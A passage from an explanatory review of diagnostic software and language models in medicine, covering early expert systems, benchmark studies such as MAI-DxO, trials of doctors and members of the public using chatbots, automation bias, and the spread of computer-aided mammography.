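MYCIN never entered routine use, and poor accuracy was not the reason. Three years before the meningitis study, Shortliffe, van Melle and colleagues (1976) wrote that it was running only in a research setting and needed more evaluation before it could be used elsewhere. Yu and colleagues still listed as open questions whether physicians would accept it, how it would affect patient care, what it would cost and what its legal status was. The *Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation*, from June 1978, illustrates the practical problem. The physician sits at a terminal and types answers to one question after another. A session could take half an hour, and MYCIN had no link to the hospital's records, so doctors had to type in results that the hospital already held. A related program, PUFF,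 which interpreted lung function tests, did go into routine use at a San Francisco hospital. It received its data directly from the measuring equipment.

### Hard cases from a journal

The Leeds program and MYCIN each covered a narrow field. INTERNIST-1, from the University of Pittsburgh, was meant to cover all of internal medicine and had a knowledge base of about 500 diseases. In 1982 Randolph Miller and its other developers tested it on 19 cases from Massachusetts General Hospital that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published as teaching exercises. In each exercise, an invited expert reviews a puzzling patient's record and proposes a diagnosis, and then a pathologist reveals the answer. The developers could therefore check the program's diagnoses against the pathologist's and compare its performance with that of the invited expert and the doctors who treated the patient.

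The 19 patients had 43 confirmed diagnoses in total. INTERNIST-1 found 25, the treating doctors 28 and the invited experts 35. Its developers concluded that it was not reliable enough for clinical use. Among other faults, it couldn't reason about anatomy or the order in which symptoms appeared, and it couldn't explain its conclusions. The developers rebuilt its knowledge base as Quick Medical Reference, or QMR, which physicians could consult much like a textbook.

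In 1994 Eta Berner and colleagues compared QMR with three competitors, Iliad, Meditel and DXplain (which outlasted the other three), on 105 difficult cases of real patients that ten specialists had contributed. The specialists also listed the diagnoses they considered reasonable for each case. Each program produced a ranked list of possible diagnoses. The correct diagnosis appeared on the list in 52% to 71% of cases, depending on the program, but the specialists considered only 19% to 37% of the suggestions relevant. On average, the programs missed more than half of the diagnoses the specialists had listed, but added about two per case that the specialists hadn't thought of and accepted as relevant. An editorial in the same journal gave the programs a C. Berner and colleagues advised that only physicians able to pick out the relevant suggestions and ignore the rest should use the programs.

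A diagnostic system scores higher when the correct diagnosis can appear anywhere in a ranked list than when it must come first. *Toward Accurate and Actionable Differential Diagnosis with Lean LLM Orchestration* tests a system called OpenMedicine AI on 302 of the journal's cases. Its first answer was correct in 46.0% of them, and its first ten included the correct diagnosis in 79.1%. A company could truthfully advertise either figure. The paper proposes a third measure, which counts a case as a success if the list would lead a clinician to order the test that settled the diagnosis, or the step just before it. This is closer to what a doctor needs from a list, though it still assumes that the doctor would follow the list.

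### A diagnosis in steps

Microsoft's MAI-DxO study, published in *Science* in October 2026, uses the same series of hospital cases as the INTERNIST-1 test, but the AI doesn't get the record at the start. Most tests of LLMs provide the record up front, often with multiple-choice answers. Dominic King, who leads Microsoft's health unit, dismissed such tests, saying "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary" in The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026).

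*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the work, describes the simulation, which uses 304 consecutive cases from 2017 to 2025 (by coincidence, the same number as in Leeds). Each case opens with two or three sentences, for instance that a 52-year-old man in Argentina has a fever, low blood oxygen and shadows on his lungs. The doctor or the AI system can then ask questions, order specific tests or commit to a final diagnosis. A separate language model, the "gatekeeper", has access to the full case file and releases a finding only in response to a specific request.

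Many requests are for tests that the real patient never had. At first the gatekeeper replied that the result was not available, but this revealed that the request followed the wrong line of inquiry. Now it makes up a result that fits the rest of the case. Physicians who reviewed 508 of its replies flagged eight as potentially problematic and agreed that none had leaked the diagnosis.

Another language model marks the final answer from 1 to 5 on criteria that physicians wrote. A mark of 4 or 5 counts as correct, meaning that the patient's treatment would be largely the same as with the published diagnosis. In the 2025 version this judge was OpenAI's o3, which the best version of MAI-DxO also used, so it might have given higher marks to answers that resembled its own. To check for errors, Nori and colleagues had physicians independently mark 112 answers, half from MAI-DxO and half from doctors.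 The physicians disagreed with the judge on five, and in four of those the judge's mark was too low. This bias therefore probably explains little of the result.

MAI-DxO is a set of instructions that makes one language model act as a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of likely diseases, another chooses tests, a third argues against the leading theory, a fourth objects to expensive tests, and the last checks the panel's work. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. The o3 model on its own settled early on antibiotic toxicity, ordered brain scans and reached the wrong diagnosis at an estimated cost of $3,431. With the panel, the same model asked whether the patient had swallowed hand sanitiser, confirmed it with a targeted test and reached the right diagnosis for $795.

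Across all the cases, the panel helped o3 less than this example suggests. It raised o3's accuracy from 78.6% to 81.9%, or to 85.5% when several panels worked in parallel. Syzov (2026), in the Ukrainian news report *Microsoft says its artificial intelligence surpasses doctors in diagnosing difficult cases*, notes that much of the improvement in the *Science* study also came from stronger underlying models. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 gave the best results.

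The doctors used for comparison changed between the two versions. In 2025 they were 21 generalists in the United States and Britain, with a median of 12 years' experience. Nori and colleagues barred them from search engines because a search could have found the answers online. The doctors were right in 19.9% of cases, and the best of them in 41%. They had no time limit but were asked to finish as many cases as possible, and they averaged under 12 minutes per case. A generalist with a baffling patient would normally take longer and ask a colleague.

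The *Science* study partly addressed this objection by also testing doctors who had textbooks and the web. Looking things up narrowed their gap with MAI-DxO by 14 points, to 47. On the more typical emergency cases the lead was 33 points, smaller, as one would expect with less unusual cases, but still very large.

Nori and colleagues conclude that the system outperformed generalists on these cases at a lower testing cost, and that clinicians in remote or poorly resourced areas might gain most from it. They write that their results don't establish its clinical efficacy, and that they don't know whether the gains carry over to common medical conditions. The cost figures are estimates based on one large American health system's price list, not patients' bills.

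### What a high score leaves open

The journal publishes cases because they are instructive, and an instructive case is usually one that ordinary doctors would get wrong. Such cases are a good test of whether software can solve hard problems, but they exaggerate the difference it would make in a clinic. Suppose that 5% of a clinic's patients are as hard as the journal's cases, and that doctors and software get 36% and 83% of those right, as in the *Science* study. Suppose also that both get 95% of the other patients right. Then the doctors are right about 92.1% of all patients and the software about 94.4%, so the software's lead falls from 47 points to just over two. If the software is 2.5 points worse than the doctors on the other patients, the lead disappears.

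Nori and colleagues point out that none of the 304 journal patients was healthy or had a harmless complaint. The test therefore can't show whether MAI-DxO does worse on such patients or how often it raises false alarms. A system that always suspected something rare would lose no points on this test, but in a clinic it would send many people for scans and biopsies. The emergency cases in the later study are a better guide to ordinary work, but people who reach an emergency department are sicker than those who visit a family doctor.

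The information in test cases is also better organized than what patients provide. MYCIN worked from summaries that somebody had compiled from the hospital chart. MAI-DxO has to select its own questions, which is an advance, but the gatekeeper's answers are in clinical language and free of the forgotten dates, misunderstood questions and withheld embarrassing facts that occur with patients. Even in Leeds, the program depended on what the registrar had noticed. The clinicians could not agree on which facts to enter for two patients, so the program produced no diagnosis for them, and the team counted both as failures.

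The comparison on 76 emergency patients in Boston avoided part of this problem by using unaltered hospital records. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports that the OpenAI model gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for physicians. That is a difference of about nine patients, small enough that chance could account for much of it. According to Michigan Public, the researchers stressed that a clinician also takes in images, sounds and the patient's manner.

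The stage of diagnosis also matters. HealthDay's *large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) describes a study by Arya Rao of Harvard Medical School and colleagues, in which current models were highly accurate on the final diagnosis but did worse at generating a differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain the symptoms. Doctors need that list early, when they are deciding which tests to order, and a score for final diagnoses doesn't measure how well a model produces it. The Boston researchers judged o1's early reasoning more favourably, so the weakness may depend on the model or on the marking scheme.

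Every score also depends on the reference diagnosis being right. If the reference is wrong in 5 cases out of 100, a perfect program will score about 95%, and one that makes the same mistakes as the reference will score 100%. Surgery or a biopsy gives a fairly reliable reference. "Non-specific abdominal pain" is less reliable, because some of the 149 Leeds patients with that diagnosis may have had mild appendicitis that settled by itself. Researchers also often leave out patients who have no clear diagnosis. The Leeds team excluded a patient whose appendicitis was still in doubt after an operation, and journals seldom print diagnostic puzzles without a solution. Many complaints in general practice go away before anyone explains them, and a test set of solved cases doesn't include those patients.

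### When the disease is rare

The hypothetical alert for infant heart defects was right only once in twelve times, and with a rarer disease even a more specific test does worse. Suppose a test has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and one person in 1,000 has the disease. Among 100,000 people, 100 are ill and the test finds 90 of them. Of the 99,900 who are well, 5% test positive, which is 4,995 people. The share of positive results that are right is

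90 ÷ (90 + 4,995) = 1.8%.

A doctor who acted on every positive result would investigate about 56 people to find one who was ill. For even half of the positive results to be right, the specificity would have to be about 99.9%. Overall accuracy is no help here. The test classifies 95% of these people correctly, but a program that called everybody healthy would classify 99.9% correctly and find no one. The same test looks quite different in other groups:

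| Share of people with the disease | Correct positives per 100,000 people | False positives per 100,000 people | Positive results that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 90 | 4,995 | 1.8% |
| 1 in 100 | 900 | 4,950 | 15% |
| 1 in 10 | 9,000 | 4,500 | 67% |
| 1 in 2 | 45,000 | 2,500 | 95% |

Researchers often assemble test sets that are half sick and half healthy, since this makes the most efficient use of a small number of cases. A product can be right in 95% of its positive results on such a set, yet wrong in 98% of them when a health service uses it to screen the public, because a much smaller share of the public is sick.

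The Leeds figures show how this could happen to a good program. In the hospital, 28% of the patients had appendicitis. Among patients with either appendicitis or non-specific pain, the program diagnosed appendicitis in 90, and 84 of them had it. If 10,000 people saw a family doctor about a stomach ache and 100 of them had appendicitis, a program with the same error rates would recognise 99 of the 100. It would also diagnose appendicitis in about 400 of the others, so only one such diagnosis in five would be right.

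The program's error rates might also change, because a test's sensitivity and specificity can differ between groups of patients. Patients whom a family doctor has already sent to hospital tend to have clearer signs than those who see the doctor on the first day of illness, so a program built on hospital patients may recognise early illness less well.

### What a large lead counts for

There is a good case that a big enough lead should outweigh these doubts. A gap of 83% to 36% over a few hundred cases is too large to be due to chance, and the judge made far too few errors to explain it. Specialists would presumably have done better than generalists, as the invited experts did in 1982, but many patients never reach a specialist. The doctors in the *Science* study also had textbooks and the web, which is roughly what a generalist working alone has. The result should therefore count for more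 than another promising score.

The lead is strong evidence that software can name the disease in difficult written cases more often than a generalist can. It quite directly supports using software to suggest diagnoses for patients who have seen several doctors without an answer. These patients resemble the people in the test set in that an unusual disease is fairly likely, the record is long, and somebody has already ruled out the common explanations. A list of suggestions adds little burden, and the doctor can check each one. epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) interprets the Boston study similarly, suggesting that advanced models may now offer high-quality second opinions but that clinicians should treat them as an adjunct until prospective studies have tested them.

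A larger lead in accuracy also helps more patients when only some of the extra correct diagnoses lead to effective treatment. If doctors act on half of those diagnoses and treatment makes a difference in a fifth of the cases where they act, a lead of 47 points helps about 5 patients in every 100 hard cases, and a lead of 12 points, as in Leeds, helps about 1. This is a good reason to fund a trial, and to test MAI-DxO before a tool with a slight advantage. But no lead will help patients if doctors ignore the output or the disease has no treatment.

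David Reich, chief clinical officer of Mount Sinai Health System in New York, who took no part in the Boston study, told Michigan Public that the model was accurate enough that it might be ready for use. He thought the open question was how to fit it into clinical work in a way that improves care.

Microsoft's next study will test MAI-DxO with emergency patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The Express Tribune reports that the researchers will test how well it sorts people in the waiting room by urgency. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that patients will interact with the system themselves, and that the researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent assessments. Real patients will replace the gatekeeper, and many of them will have nothing serious, so the study could measure false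 alarms for the first time. It would not measure what happened to the patients afterwards. Microsoft has not given a start date.

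## How doctors and patients do with the tool in hand

People using a program that names the right disease in 80% of cases will not necessarily be right in 80% of cases themselves, because they may leave out a symptom the program needs or disbelieve a correct answer. Researchers can measure users' accuracy only by testing it separately, giving people cases and a tool and marking their answers. Such experiments provide evidence at level 3 of Fryback and Thornbury's scheme, the effect on the clinician's thinking.

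Some arithmetic shows how far apart the two can be. Let *a* be the person's accuracy without the tool. Let *G* be the share of cases in which the person is wrong and the tool is right, and *L* the share in which the person is right and the tool is wrong. If the person follows the tool in a fraction *u* of the *G* cases and a fraction *m* of the *L* cases, then

accuracy with the tool = *a* + *u* × *G* − *m* × *L*.

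Suppose a doctor is right in 60% of cases and a tool in 80%, and their errors are unrelated. Then the tool is right and the doctor wrong in 32% of cases (*G*), and the reverse is true in 12% (*L*). A doctor who always knew when to follow the tool would be right in 92% of cases, better than either alone, which is the hope behind most decision support. A doctor who copied every answer would be right in 80%. One who accepted half of the tool's good corrections and a quarter of its bad ones would be right in 73%. One who accepted a quarter of the good corrections and three quarters of the bad ones would be right in 59%, slightly worse than with no tool.

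### Doctors with a program to consult

Most early studies tested the computer alone, but *Enhancement of clinicians' diagnostic reasoning by computer-based consultation* (Friedman, Elstein and Wolf, 1999) tested clinicians using it. The 216 participants, from three American medical centres, were divided equally among faculty physicians, senior residents and final-year students, so the "216 physicians" in the abstract include 72 who had not yet qualified. After some training, each person worked through nine difficult cases based on real patients, first alone and then with either Iliad or QMR, two of the programs that Eta Berner and colleagues had compared in 1994. The right diagnosis was on their lists in 39.5% of cases before they consulted the program and in 45.4% afterwards.

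The net gain was 5.9 points. In 12.0% of cases the right diagnosis was on the list only after the consultation, and in 6.0% it was there before but not after. Students gained most, so the average overstates how much the programs helped experienced doctors. Some of the gain may also have come from thinking about the cases a second time, since the study had no comparison group that reconsidered them without a program.

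Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, ran the comparison with a control group and a far more capable tool. Late in 2023 they gave 50 physicians an hour to work through up to six cases from Berner's 1994 set, which had never been published and so could not have been in GPT-4's training data. All the doctors could use Google and the usual medical references, and a random half could also use GPT-4. Graders who did not know which group a doctor was in scored the diagnoses the doctor considered, the findings for and against each, the final choice and the proposed next steps.

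Doctors' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The adjusted difference was 2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −4 to 8. GPT-4 alone, using a prompt the researchers had refined, had a median score of 92%, higher than either group of doctors.

The trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit, and later work suggests that there is one. Yesil Science's *AI helps doctors make slightly better diagnoses* (2026) reports on a meta-analysis by Tretow, Ergon and colleagues, which pooled 42 studies that compared doctors with and without an LLM. It found an average gain in diagnostic accuracy of 0.22 in Hedges' *g*, with a confidence interval from 0.18 to 0.27. Hedges' *g* is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual results vary. Goh and colleagues had planned for a standard deviation of about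 16 points, so a *g* of 0.22 would have been a gain of 3.6 points in their trial. That is well inside the trial's confidence interval and less than half of the 8 points they had designed it to detect. With a *g* of 0.22, about 59% of doctors with an LLM would do better than the average doctor without one, compared with 50% if the LLM made no difference.

*The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy* (Tretow, Schwebel and colleagues, 2025), the first version of the analysis, covered only 15 studies and 498 physicians and put the gain at 0.20. Adding 27 studies barely changed the estimate. The average covers widely varying results, and most of the studies used simulated cases. Still, Friedman and colleagues measured a gain of 0.32 on nearly the same scale with the programs of the 1990s, which is sobering. Their before-and-after design probably inflated the programs' measured benefit,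 but LLMs diagnose much better than QMR did, and one would have expected them to help their users more.

The ALLIANCE trial, which Kremer, Knitza and colleagues posted in August 2026, had a different outcome, although headlines suggested the same one. It tested Prof. Valmed, an LLM-based assistant certified for medical use in the European Union since March 2025. According to MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026), 82 physicians in Germany and Norway, about a quarter of them rheumatologists, each diagnosed three rare conditions from written cases, using either Prof. Valmed or their usual resources. Doctors with the assistant put the right diagnosis first in 33.3% of cases, compared with 35.0% for the others. Those with the assistant spent 94 seconds per case using it, while the others spent 206 seconds using their usual resources.

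Prof. Valmed on its own was also right in 33.3% of cases, so on these cases it had no superior knowledge for the doctors to waste. (A tool that always solved one of the three cases and always missed the other two would score exactly 33.3%, so the choice of cases may have mattered a lot.) Both groups started from about the same level, 22.2% and 23.3%, and improved by about the same amount, and their confidence did not differ significantly. Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026) is therefore too harsh in concluding that such tools would speed up "confident mistakes". Doctors benefit from reaching the same answers in half the time, even if they are no more accurate.

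### Members of the public

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiment on how patients without medical training do when they consult a chatbot at home. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema, and agreed on the best course of action for each on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that someone in each scenario ought to consider. Between August and October 2024, 1,298 adults in Britain played the patient. Each was randomly assigned to use one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use at home, mostly web searches and their own knowledge.

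When the researchers gave the chatbots the full scenarios, the chatbots named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same chatbots did so in less than 34.5% of cases. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as the chatbot users', so if a third of the chatbot users named one, about 47% of the control group did. The chatbots alone chose the right course of action in 56.3% of cases, while the people using them did so in at most 44.2%, about the same as the control group.

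The participants were acting out scenarios, and someone with a real headache would know more about it and care more about the answer. Fear might also make that person describe it less well. But the control group was acting too, so this can't easily explain why the chatbot users did worse. The scenarios covered common conditions, which people may recognise without help, and a chatbot might help someone with a rare disease more.

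### Where the accuracy goes

In Bean and colleagues' study, chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when they had the whole scenario, but in 66% to 73% of their conversations with users. The users included one in their final answers only about half as often as the chatbots mentioned one. The two drops were roughly similar in size.

Part of the first loss comes from information that the user never enters. In 16 of 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the user's opening message gave only partial information, and in 9 of those 16 the user never added further symptoms. Doctors are trained to ask for what is missing because patients often don't know which details matter. The chatbots were also inconsistent. Two people described a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One was told to lie down in a dark room, and the other was correctly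 told to seek emergency care.

Bean and colleagues also replaced the human participants with a language model playing the patient, a popular and much cheaper way to test medical chatbots. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than people did, and their scores on particular scenarios were unrelated to people's scores on the same scenarios. This is a reason for caution about any test that uses software in place of the patient, including the test of MAI-DxO, in which a software "gatekeeper" answered the system's questions.

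The second loss comes from correct advice that users, even experts, ignore. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, gave difficult kidney cases to 97 clinicians, three quarters of them kidney specialists. Those in the AI group wrote down up to three diagnoses, then saw GPT-5's suggestion and could revise their answer. In 178 instances the clinician was wrong at first and GPT-5 was right, and the clinician corrected the answer in 85 of these (48%). So *u* in the formula was about a half, close to the proportion in Bean and colleagues' study of laypeople.

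Ignoring advice can be reasonable. The chatbots in the British study offered an average of 2.2 possible conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these were on the doctors' lists. Of the conditions in users' final answers, 38.7% were on the lists, which suggests that users could barely tell the right suggestions from the wrong ones. Sánchez (2026) offers an explanation for this difficulty in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on doctors and AI. A radiologist can check a mark on an image by looking at the spot again, but checking a proposed diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one, so a doctor who couldn't find the answer may not recognise it either. Sánchez acknowledges that nobody has tested this directly.

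The opposite error is to accept wrong advice, which researchers call automation bias. Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms next to suggested ratings. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Wrong suggestions made even very experienced radiologists less accurate, though the size of the effect is probably different in a clinic, because a working product would not be wrong 30% of the time and no patient was waiting for the result.

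Doctors trained in the use of AI can also be misled by its errors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), 44 physicians who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI worked through six cases and could choose to consult an LLM's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations, and these doctors reasoned less accurately than the others. The trial can't show whether the course helped, since everyone had taken it. In another experiment in Sánchez's review, the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about equally whether they believed it came from an AI system or a human expert, which suggests that the problem is not specific to AI.

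Bentegeac and colleagues, by contrast, found almost no such harm. Only one of 69 initially correct answers became wrong after a wrong suggestion. The clinicians had committed to an answer before seeing GPT-5's, which may have protected them.

Studies that count how often doctors agree with a wrong suggestion overstate how much the suggestion influenced them, because doctors and software often make the same mistake independently. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) tested an assistant that generated suggestions in every consultation but displayed them in only some. When the main suggestion was wrong, doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis in 55.8% of cases if they could see it and 38.8% if they couldn't. Only that 17-point difference can be attributed to seeing the suggestion, and it was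 not statistically significant.

A tool can also mislead doctors by what it fails to mark. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 sets of mammograms with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. Their attention had presumably gone to the places the software marked, a hazard radiologists already knew from the CAD software of the 1990s. The study was small and had an unusually high share of AI errors. Even so, this loss differs from ignoring or accepting advice, because the software had given no advice about those cancers. In the formula, it would lower *a*, the person's own accuracy.

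The last mechanism may affect doctors even when the tool is switched off. Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced software to spot adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, during colonoscopy. In procedures done without the software, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients in the three months before its introduction and 22.4% in the three months after. The confidence interval for this fall of 6 percentage points runs from 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. But the mix of patients may have changed, especially if doctors began to reserve the software for certain kinds of patient, and three months is a short time. Sánchez found no other direct study of lost skill and treats this one as an early signal.

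If the loss is real, it matters most when the software fails or the doctor moves to a hospital without it. It would also distort trials. If doctors in the control group normally work with AI, they would perform below their old standard without it, and the tool would look better than it is.

### Newer models and better interfaces

These experiments used old models. Bean and colleagues, who tested chatbots from 2024, write that newer ones would probably score higher on medical benchmarks but doubt that the gain would automatically reach users. Given all the facts, the chatbots in their study already named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, so more medical knowledge could improve that result very little. A model could help users much more by asking better questions and stating its most important point more plainly, but medical benchmarks mostly don't measure either ability.

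The formula gives the same result for doctors. In the earlier example, a doctor who was right in 60% of cases reached 73% with an 80% accurate tool by accepting half of the good corrections. With a perfect tool, the same doctor would reach only 80%. The other half of the doctor's mistakes would remain until the doctor learned to trust the tool, which might well happen once the tool had a record of being right.

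The kidney trial is the best test so far of a newer model. Clinicians with GPT-5 included the right diagnosis among their three in 57.5% of cases, compared with 37.2% without it. GPT-5 alone reached 77.1%. The doctors gained far more than those in the GPT-4 trial, but the gap between them and the model was no smaller. Part of the gain may be because the control group had no other sources to consult.

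The trial also shows why a control group matters. Before they saw GPT-5's suggestions, clinicians in the AI group were right in only 25.4% of cases, compared with 37.2% in the control group, perhaps because they made less effort knowing that help was coming. They improved by 32 points on their own first answers but finished only 20 points above the control group. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* (2026) has only before-and-after figures. After seeing suggestions from Claude Sonnet 4.5, 27 mid-career Chinese orthopaedic doctors went from 42% to 69% on 40 cases, and 15 senior ones went from 59% to 83%. These gains are large enough that some would surely remain in a comparison with a control group, but probably not all.

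Changing the interface has helped doctors more than Goh and colleagues' result might suggest. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) followed up on that result by testing a version of GPT-4 instructed to collaborate on diagnostic reasoning, so that doctors didn't have to work out their own prompts. Doctors using it in two different ways scored 85% and 82%, compared with 75% for doctors with conventional resources. The AI alone scored 90%, which was 5 to 8 points above the doctors using it, down from a gap of 16 points with an ordinary chatbot. Because the models were of the same generation, much of the earlier gap must have come from how the doctors and GPT-4 worked together.

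Cusacovich and colleagues' assistant is designed to address missing information. It listens to the consultation and suggests further questions, so the doctor types nothing. In 260 simulated consultations, 13 Spanish family doctors included the right diagnosis among their three in 74.6% of cases with the assistant and 62.3% without it. Consultations took about 11% longer with the assistant. Without the assistant, the doctors could not look anything up, and one of the three researchers works for the company that makes it, so the study is worth repeating against ordinary practice.

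*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) tests a way to make physicians less likely to follow wrong AI advice. All 72 physicians in the trial could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations on six cases, three of which contained planted errors. A randomly chosen half also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a traffic light based on three other language models' ratings of the recommendation. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9. The method depends on the other models not making the same mistakes, which is more likely with planted errors than with errors a model makes on its own.

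Training may help as well. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a trial by Qazi and colleagues in a lower-middle-income country, in which doctors who had taken a course on AI scored 71.4% with an LLM and 42.6% without one. The gain is among the largest in any randomised trial of LLMs and doctors.

AI seems to improve treatment decisions too. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, a randomised trial with 92 physicians, those with GPT-4 scored between six and seven points higher on patient management questions than those with conventional resources.

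It is less clear who gains most. Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Enhance Diagnostic Reasoning of Medical Students in Rheumatology*, found that medical students with an LLM did better than both students with conventional resources and the LLM alone, a result few trials find. The students with the LLM took 505 seconds per case, against 287 for the control group. Four of the same researchers later worked on ALLIANCE, where qualified doctors with Prof. Valmed were faster but no more accurate. The tools and cases differed, but it is possible that the students gained because they spent the extra time questioning the LLM's answers. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025), too, less experienced doctors improved with an LLM's suggestions and specialists did not. But the senior orthopaedic doctors in China improved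 almost as much as their juniors, and Bentegeac and colleagues found no clear difference by experience. Specialists have less to gain only where they already know about as much as the model.

### Leaving out the clinician

The trials in the following table used different measures, so the figures can be compared only within a row. The control group's figure in the last row is the estimate from the odds above.

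| Trial | Users | Without the tool | With the tool | Tool alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 50 physicians | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues | Clinicians | 75% | 82% and 85% | 90% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | 97 clinicians | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |
| ALLIANCE | 82 physicians | 35.0% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Bean and colleagues | 1,298 members of the public | About 47% | Under 34.5% | 94.9% |

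In every row except ALLIANCE, the tool did better alone than when a person used it. For written cases, these figures support letting the AI work without a clinician. But Goh and colleagues warn against drawing that conclusion from their result, because clinicians had selected and summarised the facts in each case, as somebody had for MYCIN.

Evidence from less controlled settings is less favourable. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a 2026 systematic review of 4,609 studies of LLMs in medicine. The models beat humans in only a third of direct comparisons, and did so less often as the tasks became more realistic and the clinicians more experienced. Many of those studies must have used models that are now out of date, so the proportion has probably risen.

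AI already works without a clinician in at least one narrow task. Sánchez describes a trial with 900 people with diabetes in which software examined photographs of the retina for damage from the disease, with no specialist checking its readings. It had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%. The software works from a standard photograph, so the patient doesn't have to decide what to mention. A chatbot has to get its facts from the patient, and when no clinician stands between the two, as in Bean and colleagues' experiment, the patient's errors replace the doctor's.

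Many people who consult a chatbot would not otherwise have seen a doctor that day, so the fair comparison for them is with a web search and their own judgement. In 2024, people relying on those did better than chatbot users at naming a condition and no worse at deciding where to go for help. Whether this is still true of current models can be tested cheaply. Bean and colleagues paid each participant £2.25, or about £2,900 in all, and the developer of a health chatbot could run the same experiment before every release.

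## Trial conditions and everyday practice: computer-aided mammography

The experiments with doctors and chatbots mostly measured efficacy, meaning how well something works under study conditions. Effectiveness is how well it works in ordinary practice, with the usual staff, patients and time pressure. The best-documented gap between the two involves computer-aided detection (CAD) for mammograms, the X-ray images used to screen women for breast cancer. CAD software marks suspicious spots on medical images. It did well in early studies, and ten years after its approval in the United States, radiologists were using it on most of the country's screening mammograms. By then, the first large studies of everyday practice had already found little or no benefit.

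### From approval to routine use

About five in every 1,000 screening mammograms show a cancer, and radiologists overlook some cancers that are visible in hindsight. The first commercial CAD program, R2 Technology's ImageChecker M1000, was supposed to catch these overlooked cancers. It digitised the films with a laser and searched for groups of three or more bright spots, which can be calcium deposits, and for larger masses with lines radiating from the centre. *Expanding Horizons*, a review of AI in breast imaging, notes that the program's developers trained it on only several hundred cases.

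The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved ImageChecker on 26 June 1998. According to its entry in FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* database, radiologists should read the films as usual and only then check the program's marks for anything they missed. Oncology NEWS International's *FDA Approves ImageChecker Computer System* reported that the device raised radiologists' detection rate from about 80 cancers in 100 to almost 88.

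Much of the early evidence came from reader studies, in which radiologists interpret a prepared set of old images. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 mammograms that had originally been judged normal. Cancer was found in 31 of the women before their next screening. The radiologists flagged 32.2% of these cancers without CAD and 42.1% with it. With CAD, they also flagged more of the women without cancer, 23.9% compared with 16.9%.

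Freer and Ulissey's 2001 study tested computer-aided detection in a working clinic, a community breast centre in Texas. The radiologist read each of 12,860 mammograms and recorded a decision, then looked at the software's marks and could change the decision. The marks increased the number of cancers found by 19.5%, from 41 to 49, and the share at an early stage rose from 73% to 78%. The radiologists recalled 7.7% of women for further tests, compared with 6.5% on the first reading. Freer told a radiologists' meeting that no other new technology had raised the detection rate by 20% at once, CancerNetwork reported.

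Congress required Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, to cover CAD, and Medicare raised its payment for the software in 2002. In 2001, radiologists used CAD on fewer than 5% of American screening mammograms. AuntMinnie's *Study finds rapid growth in mammo CAD utilization* reports that the share among Medicare patients was 39% in 2004 and 74% in 2008.

### Results in ordinary practice

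In 2004 David Gur and colleagues at the University of Pittsburgh published one of the first large-scale checks of CAD. A group of 24 radiologists read about 59,000 mammograms with CAD and 56,000 without it, and their rates of recall and cancer detection were almost the same.

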